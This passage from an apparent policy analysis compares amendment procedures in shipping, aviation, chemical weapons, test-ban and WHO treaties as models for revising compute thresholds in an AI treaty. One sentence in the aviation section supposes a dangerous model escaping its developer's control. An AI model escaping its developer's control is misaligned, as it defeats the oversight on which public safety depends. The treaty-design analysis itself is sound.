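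Some treaties have rules meant to settle in advance which changes can be made by silence. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, limits its simplified procedure to changes of "an administrative or technical nature". MARPOL has no such test for its annexes, so in October 2025 governments had to decide whether to count silence as acceptance when they already knew which answer would help their side. If an AI treaty gave its parties the same choice for each new compute threshold, they would probably have the same argument whenever a threshold was controversial.

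### Contested changes that went through

Despite the framework's troubles, tacit acceptance can work for controversial changes, and it has done so for Annex VI. In July 2011 the committee adopted the first mandatory energy-efficiency standards for new ships by 49 votes to 5, after a long dispute over whether developing countries should have to meet the same standards as rich ones. China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were among those that voted against. The standards took effect through tacit acceptance on 1 January 2013.

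A more recent example comes from the dispute over the framework itself. Several smaller changes to Annex VI were also part of the October 2025 draft amendment and stalled when the session adjourned. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments and expected governments to bring them back separately. IMO circulated them again on 24 October, a week after the adjournment, and the committee adopted them the following spring.

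IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026) records opposition to these changes. One of them makes the North-East Atlantic an emission control area, where ships must meet stricter limits on air pollution. Russia argued that the case for such a large area was inadequate and reserved its position. Russia also objected to a rule giving governments access to a database of named ships' fuel consumption. The committee's chair proposed a compromise under which a government can require IMO to get its express approval before including its ships in the database. The United States then complained that delegates had not received the new wording in advance, and also reserved its position.

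The committee adopted the amendments anyway, under tacit acceptance. They will count as accepted on 1 March 2027 unless enough parties object before then, and will enter into force on 1 September. Parties could still block them, so this is a weaker example than the 2011 standards. But it shows that the committee was willing to use tacit acceptance despite the reservations of two powerful states, only months after failing to agree on using it for the framework.

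A contested amendment can therefore pass if its opponents make up no more than a third of the votes on adoption and then fall short of a blocking minority until the objection period ends. Controversy matters because it can increase their number, particularly when an amendment is important enough for a government to seek allies against it. On this view, whether a change is technical or political matters less. The emission control area is a technical measure that imposes real costs, and Russia opposed it, but there is no sign that many others did.

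The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the December postponement to "a handful of countries". That seems to understate the opposition to the framework. The October 2025 motion to adjourn passed with the votes of 57 countries, and those votes counted even though some of the countries may have been responding to pressure.

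### How much of the failure was due to the procedure

The National Law Review reports that the Trump administration threatened retaliation in 2025 against countries that supported the framework. In December 2026 the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, Laura DiBella, threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of supporting states, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by The Maritime Executive. A government that fears sanctions has reason to withhold its support whether the treaty requires it to vote, sign or simply not object.

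The dispute over acceptance was only one of several. In October 2025 SYBAss, an association of superyacht builders, listed it among the main disputed points, along with compliance costs, the timetable and overlap with regional rules. In 2026 the arguments were mainly about the fund, the emissions limits and other ways for ships to comply. The United States rejected any global carbon levy and proposed a voluntary reward scheme. Explicit acceptance would not have met that objection, although it would have made the levy easier to stop.

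Tacit acceptance probably did affect when the opponents fought. Once the committee had adopted the framework, they would have needed a blocking minority to send in formal objections. Before adoption, they needed only a majority for a motion to adjourn, and a government could vote for that without openly opposing the framework. Under explicit acceptance, opponents would have had less reason to hurry. They could have let the committee adopt the amendment and then spent years persuading other governments not to ratify it, and many would have been slow to ratify anyway.

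The objection period remains untested because the committee never adopted the framework, so governments had no amendment to object to. The large ship registries could have tested it seriously. Some large flag states joined the opposition in December 2026, and registries with half the world's tonnage could block the framework under either procedure, by objecting under tacit acceptance or by not accepting it under explicit acceptance.

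## Standards that a state may depart from by notice: the aviation annexes

Shipping's procedure gives governments a fixed period in which to object to a new rule. Civil aviation makes opting out easier, because a government can let a standard take effect for everyone else and give notice that its own practice differs. This procedure comes from the *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, signed on 7 December 1944. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Its technical rules are in nineteen annexes. ICAO counts over 12,000 standards and recommended practices in these annexes and six related sets of procedures.

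### How the Council makes a standard

Article 37 lists the subjects on which ICAO is to adopt standards, including pilots' licences, airworthiness, airports and air traffic control, and allows others that affect safety or efficiency. Article 54(l) makes the ICAO Council, a smaller body that the member states elect every three years, responsible for adopting them. Under Article 90, two-thirds of the Council must vote for an annex or an amendment to one. That was 24 votes when the Council had 36 members, and will be 27 once it has 40, the size a treaty amendment has allowed since June 2026. The Council then sends the text to every contracting state. The text takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of all contracting states register their disapproval before then.

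A small group of states can therefore make a rule that stands unless a much larger group disapproves. With 193 parties, 97 would have to disapprove to stop it, whereas 65 objections would be enough under the SOLAS rule. The Chicago Convention also has no equivalent of shipping's tonnage test. The big aviation countries have their influence earlier, through the Council, where Article 50(b) requires adequate representation for states "of chief importance in air transport".

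There is no known case of a majority disapproving an annex or an amendment. One reason is that 97 governments are hard to organise in a few months. Another is that ICAO asks all its members for comments before the Council votes, so a proposal that half of them opposed would be unlikely to reach a vote. Some amendments pass the Council without opposition. The *Report on ICAO Council 210th session* records a 2017 amendment on pilots' licences that passed by 35 votes to none, with one member absent. The most important reason is probably that Article 38 lets a government depart from a standard alone, so it does not need 96 others to join it.

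### Article 38 and its limits

A state may depart from a standard under Article 38 if it finds full compliance "impracticable" or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule. It must notify ICAO immediately of the difference between its own practice and the standard. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has sixty days from the amendment's adoption to report the difference or say what it proposes to do. The Council must then inform all other states.

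The state judges for itself whether compliance is impracticable and needs nobody's approval. Its notice does not expire, whereas the delay under SOLAS lasts one year. A state can also depart from a standard it has followed for decades.

A national rule can differ from an ICAO standard by being stricter. ICAO's guidance, as described in a European Commission (2025) proposal on aviation emissions, has three categories of difference: rules that are stricter than the standard, rules that are different in character, and rules that are less protective or only partly in place.

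Article 38 applies only to standards, which are specifications that ICAO considers necessary for safe or regular international flight. ICAO considers recommended practices merely desirable. In Annex 19, on safety management, a standard says that states "shall" give their aviation authorities enough money and qualified staff, while a recommended practice says that they "should" pay inspectors well enough to keep them. A state that does not follow the recommendation on pay has no duty to report this, although ICAO's Assembly has urged states to notify departures from recommended practices too (ICAO, 2017).

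States may not depart from the rules of the air over the high seas. Under Article 12, the rules there are those made under the convention. Annex 2 contains them, including the rule on which of two converging aircraft must give way. A state can have a different rule over its own territory, since every pilot who flies there must follow it. No state can impose a single rule over the high seas, so two aircraft from countries with different rules could each expect the other to turn. In that airspace, the Council can bind a state that disagrees, unless a majority of all the parties disapprove.

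### An airport amendment of 2022

Annex 14 contains the standards for airports, and a recent change to its first volume, Amendment 17, shows how long the procedure takes. ICAO (2025) used this amendment as an example when training officials in Malaysia to file differences.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2022 | The Council adopts the amendment |
| 30 March 2022 | ICAO sends it to states |
| 6 May 2022 | Sixty days have passed since adoption, the limit in Article 38 |
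| 18 July 2022 | The amendment takes effect; disapprovals must arrive before this date |
| 3 October 2022 | Notices of differences must arrive before this date |
| 3 November 2022 | The amendment becomes applicable |

ICAO's timetable gave states 210 days to notify differences instead of the sixty in the convention. The longer period was sensible, because the sixty days ran out ten weeks before the deadline for disapproval, when states could not yet be certain that the amendment would take effect. It also gave governments time to find out whether their own rules differed. But other states might then have only a month's warning of a difference before the new standard applied.

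These dates are close to the normal pattern. In ICAO's chart, an amendment takes effect about four months after adoption and becomes applicable about four months after that. States are supposed to use the second interval to change their own rules. Amendment 17 became applicable just under eight months after the vote, while the ordinary SOLAS procedure takes at least eighteen months.

The work before the vote takes longer. A panel of experts drafts the proposal, and the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, sends it to states for comment before making a recommendation to the Council. ICAO says this usually takes about two years. On that schedule, the proposal for Amendment 17 would have dated from early 2020, and the whole process would have taken about 32 months. If the computation needed for a given AI capability halved every year, a compute threshold would become about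 1.6 times too high in the eight months after the vote, but more than six times too high over the full 32 months. An AI treaty that copied only the steps after the vote would still need a faster way to draft and review proposals.

### What states do, and what they report

Nobody seems to have published a total for the differences that states have filed, or for those they have failed to file. With 12,000 provisions and 193 states, there are about 2.3 million combinations of a state and a provision, so even if states complied in 95 per cent of them, there would be over 100,000 departures.

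ICAO reports that 188 states had notified differences through its electronic system as of 2024. That count may overstate participation, because ICAO started the system in January 2011 by transferring information on 153 states from its audit checklists, and then asked those states to confirm it. According to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, 43 per cent of states used the system from 2022 to 2024. The Council amended several annexes in those three years, so many of the other states' entries were probably out of date.

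The audits suggest that many departures go unreported. Just over 60 per cent of audited states have an effective system for finding their differences and notifying ICAO. About 80 per cent have trouble identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the national manual that foreign pilots and airlines rely on. A third of states lack full procedures for updating their aviation laws or regulations on time when an annex is amended. A state that has neither updated its rules nor checked them against the new standard may not know it has a difference to report.

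ICAO began these audits in 1999 and had audited 187 states by the end of 2024. For the 2022 to 2024 audits, its teams worked from a list of 790 questions about a government's ability to supervise aviation safety. The main score, called effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions that a state answers satisfactorily. The average rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024 among the 159 states with results under the current system. (A Council paper for the 2025 Assembly gives 67.71 per cent for the same date.) The score measures a government's ability to enforce the standards, not the share of them that the state follows.

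States' scores also often fall. When ICAO audited a state more than once in those ten years, the score rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. Much of the problem is a shortage of qualified staff. In 45 per cent of states, the authorities cannot reliably recruit and keep enough of them, partly because airlines pay better.

For the most serious failings, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". Its Assembly paper (ICAO, 2025) lists nine that remained unresolved at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO was once much less willing to name states. *Leading a Quest for Transparency* (Rosenkrans, 2007) reports that in November 2004 the Air Navigation Commission rejected a proposal to publicly identify 36 states that had made little progress in correcting their deficiencies. In March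 2006, most national aviation chiefs agreed to more openness because some states were still making too little progress.

### What a departure can cost

A state that departs from a standard cannot make other states accept the certificates and licences that result. Under Article 33, governments must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if these were issued under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Under Article 39, if an aircraft did not meet an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must include or have attached a full list of the ways it fell short. The licence of a pilot who does not fully meet the international standard must carry a similar list. Under Article 40, an aircraft or pilot with such a list may fly internationally only with the permission of each state entered.

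New standards have exceptions for equipment and people already in the system. A new airworthiness standard does not apply to aircraft types that manufacturers submit for approval within three years of its adoption. Pilots who already have licences when a new standard is adopted, or who get them within a year, can have up to five years from its adoption to meet it. These provisions protect investments made under the old rules, much as SOLAS does for existing ships.

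Some governments apply more pressure than the convention requires. Since 1992 the United States has assessed whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add new services to the United States. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. In 2015, after ICAO auditors found serious problems with Thailand's supervision of its airlines, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded the country's rating. A notice under Article 38 would not have excused these problems. ICAO lifted its safety concern in 2017, after Thailand rechecked its airlines.

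If states comply because they want access to foreign airspace, they should comply better with standards for aircraft and crews, which go abroad, than with those for airports and accident investigation, which do not. The audit scores fit this prediction fairly well.

| Area audited | Average score in 2014 | Average score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 74.5% | 82.5% |
| Licensing and training | 69.6% | 74.5% |
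| Aircraft operations | 64.9% | 71.9% |
| Air navigation services | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Airports | 60.1% | 66.4% |
| Accident investigation | 53.5% | 56.1% |

The three areas that matter most for flying abroad had the highest scores in both years, which is suggestive but not proof. ICAO points out that it began auditing the three lowest-scoring areas only in 2005, six years after the others, so states have had less time to improve them. Many countries also have few accidents to investigate and may spend little on preparing for one.

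The notice procedure also does little to reward honesty. A state that files a difference tells every other government that its rules may not meet the standard, while a state that files nothing appears to comply. The certificate rules apply to both, but a foreign inspector is more likely to look for a problem that the state has declared. Audits reduce the advantage of not filing by finding some undeclared differences, but states can have them postponed, and ICAO postponed ten safety audits and related activities at states' request in the three years to 2024.

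### Whether easy departure weakens the standards

The annexes change often. The 2017 amendment on pilots' licences was number 174 to Annex 1, and by March 2022 the Council had reached number 178, which introduced electronic licences. In 2025 it adopted further standards on navigation, airports and weather services, according to ADS's *ICAO updates air navigation and safety standards* (2025). The convention's own articles change far more slowly. The October 2016 amendments to enlarge the Council and the Air Navigation Commission needed 128 ratifications, the last of which arrived on 12 June 2026. Earlier amendments to enlarge the same two bodies, which the Assembly adopted in 1989 and 1990, were still not in force on 1 January 2000, according to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000).

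Governments have also amended SOLAS often without ratification, although they have much less freedom to depart from the result. States can therefore revise rules often without an easy right to depart from them. In aviation, that right more plausibly explains why states accept such short notice from the Council, on which most of them have no seat. A government that cannot be ready in eight months can file a difference, so it has less reason to press for a later date or a weaker standard.

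The right to file differences may also have helped ICAO adopt a measure much like the one that divided IMO. In 2018 the Council adopted a carbon offsetting scheme for international flights as a new volume of Annex 16, under which airlines buy credits to cover some of their emissions. States that disliked parts of the scheme could file differences, and the European Commission's 2025 proposal concerns such differences, where European law does not match the annex. The comparison with shipping is imperfect because ICAO also left participation in the offsetting voluntary until 2027.

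The main weakness in practice is that states declare too few of their differences under Article 38. A declared difference does limited harm because other governments can see it and decide what to accept, but an undeclared one leaves pilots and inspectors relying on a standard that the state does not apply. Frequent amendments make this worse for understaffed authorities, which must compare each one with national law. The United States and Thailand pointed out in a 2022 paper for ICAO's Assembly that changing an applicability date after publication takes another amendment, so ICAO cannot easily slow down once it has set a date.

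An undeclared difference in the legal limit would be easier to spot for a compute threshold than for an aviation standard, because governments would have only one number, or a few, to compare with national law. A country could notify the others that it would keep its threshold for safety testing at 10²⁶ FLOP when they moved to 10²⁵, and they could refuse to recognise its approvals for models between the two. Such departures might be tolerable for a duty to test or report. They would work badly for a ban on training above a certain size, because refusing to let a model be sold would not remove the danger if someone stole it or it escaped its developer's control. A ban would need something closer to the high-seas rule, with one limit and no right to depart from it.

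## One objection forces a vote: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and has 193 parties. If one party objects to a change in a technical annex, silence no longer counts as acceptance, and all the parties must decide the matter together. Their decision binds the objector too, whereas in civil aviation a government that dislikes a new standard can file a difference and keep its existing practice.

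The parties act through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Every party has a vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. An Executive Council of 41 member states supervises the work between sessions, and a Director-General runs the staff, called the Technical Secretariat.

### Which changes qualify

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments* sets out two ways to change the treaty. Amending the articles takes a special conference, which the parties hold only if at least a third of them support it within 30 days of receiving the text. A majority of all parties must then vote in favour, and a single vote against blocks the amendment. An adopted amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained or stayed away, 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

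Paragraphs 4 and 5 provide an easier procedure for changing the annexes when a change relates "only to matters of an administrative or technical nature". The drafters excluded some rules from this procedure, however technical the change. Most of these rules concern the protection of confidential information or challenge inspections, in which one party demands a search of a site in another at short notice. They affect how much of a state's secrets inspectors can see, which is probably why the drafters let each state keep a veto over changes to them.

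By contrast, every change to the Annex on Chemicals must go through the easier procedure. The annex contains three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them, while the other two cover chemicals with more peaceful uses. Because the easier procedure is mandatory, a government has little room to argue that adding a chemical is too political for it, as some governments argued about the shipping charge in 2025. The Conference has still taken care to record that its changes to Schedule 1 met the test in paragraph 4.

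With the other annexes, the parties can dispute whether a change is technical. The Council considers this first, and if a state objects to its recommendation, the Conference decides the question by a two-thirds majority, as it does the change itself. A government that thinks a change is political can therefore be outvoted and lose the veto it would have had under the ordinary procedure.

### The 90 days of silence

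Only a party can propose a change. It sends the text to the Director-General, who must promptly pass it on to all the other parties and evaluate its consequences within 60 days. The Council has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject the change, and either recommendation needs 28 votes, two-thirds of the Council's members. The parties then have 90 days from receiving the recommendation to object. If none does, the recommendation stands. An approved change enters into force for every party 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Council has recommended a different interval or the Conference decides on one.

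If any state objects, the Conference decides at its next session "as a matter of substance". Delegates must first try for consensus. If they fail, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours while talks continue, after which two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the change. CBW Events' *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports from the meeting, describes delegates applying the same rule to the agency's budget. They still disagreed after the 24 hours, so they voted, and the budget passed by 106 votes to 19. With 125 votes cast, it needed 84 to pass, so 42 votes against would have blocked it.

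One objection ends the silent procedure for everyone, but the objector then needs many other governments to vote with it to block the change. If it loses, the change binds it on the same day as every other party, and it can avoid the change only by withdrawing from the whole convention. Under SOLAS, by contrast, a government whose objection fails to block an amendment is not bound by the new rule.

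If the Council recommends rejecting a proposal, a single government can also object and send the proposal to the Conference, where it may still pass. The convention has no rule for a Council that cannot agree to recommend either adoption or rejection, although 14 members could cause this by withholding their votes from both.

Without an objection, the procedure can take up to about 360 days, plus a few for notices to arrive. This allows 90 days for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 before entry into force. The Director-General's 60 days don't add to the total because they and the Council's 90 both run from receipt of the proposal, as Fernando Arias described them in the OPCW's *Opening Remarks of the Director-General* (2019). A SOLAS amendment takes at least 24 months from circulation, about twice as long.

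If a party objects, the proposal must also wait for the Conference to meet. If the objection arrived on the last day allowed and the annual session had just ended, the procedure could take about two years, unless the parties held a special session sooner.

### The shellfish exception

The parties first used the procedure to solve a food-safety problem. Some marine algae produce saxitoxin, a poison that builds up in shellfish. Saxitoxin is on Schedule 1, so a state had to notify the OPCW 30 days before transferring any of it to another state. Laboratories, however, need tiny amounts to calibrate the standard test for contaminated shellfish.

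The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reported that deliveries of the toxin that had once taken days could now take six to eight weeks. More than thirty countries were monitoring their shellfish, and nobody could predict when the algae would bloom. Scientists at the seminar, held that September, warned that the 30-day notice put lives at risk. They thought transfers of less than 5 milligrams would meet urgent research and public health needs. One supplier shipped saxitoxin in units of 0.36 milligrams, and the amounts needed for monitoring were far below a lethal dose.

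The parties made an exception for transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, which governments can now report at the time of transfer. The OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) says the change took effect on 31 October 1999, thirteen months after the seminar. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI* gives 9 March 2000. The OPCW's date is more likely to be right, since Finland timed its new law to start on the same day as the change.

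The dates also suggest that no state objected. The notice of approval would have gone out about 4 May 1999, the usual 180 days before 31 October. The Conference had met the previous November and did not meet again until the end of June, so the parties most likely approved the change by silence. The change was easy to accept because it relaxed a rule that was hindering public health and created no obvious military risk.

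### The Novichok agents

The next change was much harder. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. They used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent.

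No Novichok was on any of the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, write that Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but did not try to include them when negotiating the convention, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. An easier amendment procedure would not have removed either reason for leaving them out.

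The attack changed governments' minds, but none of them made a formal proposal for seven months. Kelle, in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces the first mention of a change to a statement by Guatemala on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later, Russia itself suggested that the Director-General draft one, although he had no power to propose it. Finally, on 16 October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. (Some accounts give the date as 25 October, when the OPCW circulated the text.)

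| Step | Latest day if nobody objects | Joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General receives the proposal | 0 | 16 October 2018 (day 0) |
| Director-General evaluates it | 60 | 14 December 2018 (day 59) |
| Council makes its recommendation | 90 | 14 January 2019 (day 90) |
| Objection period ends | about 180 | Russia objects on 9 April 2019 (day 175) |
| Conference decides | not needed | 27 November 2019 (day 407) |
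| Director-General notifies the approval | about 180 | 10 December 2019 (day 420) |
| Change enters into force | about 360 | 7 June 2020 (day 600) |

The Director-General and the Council used almost all the time they had. The Council recommended adoption by consensus, but the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019) records that Russia "disassociated itself" from it, meaning that Russia put its disagreement on record without opposing the decision. Russia then objected 85 days into the 90-day objection period.

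Russia's foreign ministry called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and one of the chemicals in it "theoretical", according to Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*. The British ambassador called the objection a cynical attempt to undermine the OPCW.

If nobody had objected, the change would have entered into force around 11 October 2019. Russia's objection delayed it by about 240 days, nearly all of them spent waiting for the Conference to meet. CBW Events reports that delegates then adopted the change within seconds because nobody asked to speak. If the computation needed for a given AI capability halved every year, a compute threshold would be about twice as high as it should be after the 360 days of an uncontested change, and about three times as high after 600. An AI treaty could avoid much of the extra delay by requiring a meeting, or a vote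 by correspondence, soon after an objection.

### The bargain over Russia's list

Russia's ambassador, Shulgin (2019), described his country in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* as "an initiator" of the work to extend the schedules. Russia's own proposal reached the Director-General on 30 November 2018, six weeks after the joint one, and had five elements. The first two covered some of the same Novichoks as the joint proposal, but far fewer. The third was one further Novichok. The fourth was two families of carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth was a group of chemicals that some published sources had identified as Novichoks.

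The Secretariat concluded that the fifth element did not meet the convention's guidelines for Schedule 1. Under these guidelines, governments consider whether anyone has developed or used a chemical as a weapon, how toxic it is, how closely it resembles chemicals already on the list, and whether it has much peaceful use. Many delegations were content with the other four elements, but Russia had submitted all five as a package, and the Council voted the package down on 25 February 2019.

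Kelle treats this vote as a decision to reject the proposal. In the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the Conference refers more cautiously to the "outcome" of the meeting. The difference could have mattered, because a state can challenge a recommendation to reject, but the convention has no rule for a failure to recommend anything. In practice, this does not seem to have stopped the process. Burundi objected to the result on 9 April, the same day Russia objected to the joint proposal, and both texts went to the Conference.

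On 30 April, Russia offered talks on merging the two proposals. The three sponsors of the joint proposal refused and insisted on separate decisions. In September, Russia dropped the fifth element, which had little chance of support after the Secretariat's evaluation. On 27 November the Conference adopted both texts by consensus. The decisions were formally separate, as the sponsors wanted, but delegates adopted them together with one fall of the gavel, much as Russia had suggested.

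Russia probably could not have defeated the joint proposal in a vote. The day after the Conference adopted it, Russia voted against the budget, and only 18 other governments joined it. The budget was a different question, but support for the joint proposal was probably at least as broad. Burundi's objection had already brought the chemicals Russia had proposed before the Conference, so Russia did not need to object for that purpose. Russia's objection stopped the joint proposal from taking effect first, which kept the two proposals on the same timetable and gave the other side a reason to deal with both.

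The sponsors gave up little, because their two families already covered Russia's first two elements, and the third and fourth met the guidelines. In return, nobody could later call the change illegitimate for having passed over opposition. This mattered to them because Russia, China, Iran and Syria were still making that complaint about a 2018 vote to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons. Russia got a list that named agents from an American research programme as well as a Soviet one. That may have made the result easier to accept, although Russia has consistently denied ever producing Novichoks.

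The guidelines probably helped too. Governments could reject the fifth element without rejecting everything Russia proposed, and the Secretariat had already given them a technical reason for rejecting it. A dispute over a compute threshold would be harder to settle this way unless the treaty explained what the threshold was meant to cover.

### What a gap in the list leaves uncovered

Parties do not seem to have changed the schedules again since June 2020, and there is no known formal proposal to do so, though they soon had a reason to consider one. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. At Germany's request, the OPCW analysed samples from him and found a nerve agent that was not on any schedule, although its structure combined features of several chemicals added two months earlier.

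Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of gaps like this in April 2020. Two of the new entries cover whole families of Novichoks, but another, based on the third element of Russia's proposal, names a single compound, so someone could make a close relative of it that isn't on the list. Costanzi and Koblentz recommended adding the rest of that compound's family, another related family and more of the carbamates.

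But a chemical can be illegal as a weapon without being on a schedule. Article II of the convention defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their ingredients, except those intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry, and held in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The Novichok used in Salisbury in March 2018 was therefore a chemical weapon two years before it was added to a schedule. The introduction to the schedules, reprinted in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), confirms that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

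The schedules mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Once a chemical is on Schedule 1, a state may make or keep it only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and in small quantities. It must also declare the facilities that work with the chemical, report their activities each year, admit inspectors and give notice of transfers. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave existing facilities until 2 October 2020 to make their first declarations about the new entries. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt.

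A gap in the list therefore makes a weapon harder to find but does not make it lawful. A late entry also does harm, because governments did not have to declare facilities that they had dismantled before the change took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that this could apply to the chemical weapons centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre. Whatever Russia's motive, the extra eight months gave any government with such a site more time to close it.

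Kelle argues that the Navalny case shows the limits of any list, and recommends that the parties reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion instead of only adding new entries. His argument is persuasive on the use and possession of chemical weapons, but inspectors still need to know which chemicals to look for.

An outdated compute threshold could do more harm than an outdated schedule if the threshold defined what was illegal. Developers could then lawfully train a model just below it, however dangerous the result. The treaty could instead ban certain dangerous models whatever their size, and use the threshold only to decide who must report and accept inspections. An outdated threshold would then weaken monitoring but leave the ban intact. Such a ban would be harder to write for AI than for chemicals, because a developer can produce a dangerous model without intending any harm.

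### The same clause in the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, has almost the same procedure in Article VII. The test for administrative or technical changes is the same, as are the periods for evaluation, recommendation, objection and entry into force. One objection again sends the proposal to a conference of all the parties, and an approved change binds every party.

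The two treaties differ in what their parties may change this way. Under the test-ban treaty, they may change the rules for the worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions, the list of its stations, the measures for screening out natural events such as earthquakes, and the rules on voluntary notice of large chemical explosions. They may not change the rules for on-site inspections through this procedure. As with challenge inspections for chemical weapons, the drafters considered foreign inspectors' access to a state's territory too sensitive for a procedure in which a state could be outvoted.

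No government has ever used the clause, because the treaty is still not in force after thirty years. It needs ratification by all 44 states named in one of its annexes, and several of them, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The drafters made it possible to change the list of monitoring stations within a year, but they let any one of the 44 states keep the treaty from entering into force.

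## Each state may opt out alone: health, whaling, fisheries and chemicals

A government can refuse an amendment to the International Health Regulations and remain a party, whereas one that loses the vote on a chemical schedule must accept the change or leave the convention. The Regulations govern how countries detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks. An amendment takes effect on a set date for every party that has not given notice of refusal, however many others refuse. If 100 of the 197 parties refused, it would still bind the other 97. The refusal must arrive by a deadline, unlike a notification of differences in aviation.

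Treaties on whaling, fisheries and hazardous chemicals have similar rules. Their records differ widely, mostly because a refusal harms the other parties much more in some of these fields than in others.

### How the Health Regulations change

The Regulations come from the World Health Organization (WHO). Article 21 of its Constitution lets the World Health Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, adopt binding regulations in five fields, including quarantine. Under Article 22, these come into force for all members after due notice, except for members that notify the Director-General of "rejection or reservations" within the period stated in the notice. A state that joins the WHO therefore agrees that its silence will count as acceptance of these regulations.

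The Assembly can change any part of the Regulations this way, including the articles on how to amend them. SOLAS, by contrast, requires explicit acceptance for changes to its amendment procedure. In May 2022 the Assembly used this power to speed up later amendments, cutting the objection period from 18 months to 10 and the time from notice to entry into force from 24 months to 12.

The change to shorter periods was itself subject to the longer ones, so it took effect only on 31 May 2024. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected it. Iran gave no reason. The Dutch government could not complete its constitutional procedure in time, and New Zealand wanted more time to consider the change. Slovakia objected to the substance because it expected a large set of amendments soon and did not want less time to study them. All four kept the old periods for later amendments, so the Regulations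 now have two timetables.

The amendments Slovakia was expecting were adopted on 1 June 2024, one day after the new periods took effect. The Director-General sent the formal notice 110 days later, on 19 September. Governments then had until 19 July 2025 to refuse, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, fifteen and a half months after adoption. At the yearly halving assumed for the other treaties, a compute threshold would be about two and a half times too high by then. Nearly a quarter of the delay came before the objection period started, and a treaty could prevent that by setting a deadline for the notice.

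### Who refused the 2024 amendments

*The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) calls these amendments the most significant reform of the Regulations since 2005. They create a new, higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". They also require each country to have a national authority for the Regulations, set up a mechanism to coordinate funding, and make equity and solidarity guiding principles. The Assembly adopted them by consensus, but eleven governments then rejected them.

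| State | WHO received the rejection | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 21 February 2025 | Parliament had not yet approved the amendments |
| Israel | 4 July 2025 | "The current circumstances" |
| Canada | 8 July 2025 | It needed time to finish its treaty procedure |
| Czech Republic | 14 July 2025 | It could not meet its constitutional requirements in time |
| Germany | 14 July 2025 | Its legislation was still in progress |
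| Philippines | 15 July 2025 | It had to complete domestic legal steps first |
| Austria | 17 July 2025 | Parliament had not yet approved the amendments |
| United States | 17 July 2025 | None in the notice, but sovereignty in a public statement |
| Argentina | 18 July 2025 | A review of the legal, institutional and budgetary implications |
| Italy | 18 July 2025 | None |
| Brazil | 19 July 2025 | Congress had to approve the amendments |

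Two others made reservations. Switzerland made one on 10 July about the duty to manage misinformation, on which it intends to follow its own law and protect freedom of expression. The Holy See, which is not a WHO member, made two the next day. One lets it decide case by case whether to follow the new funding mechanism, and the other keeps its disputes with the WHO out of the Health Assembly.

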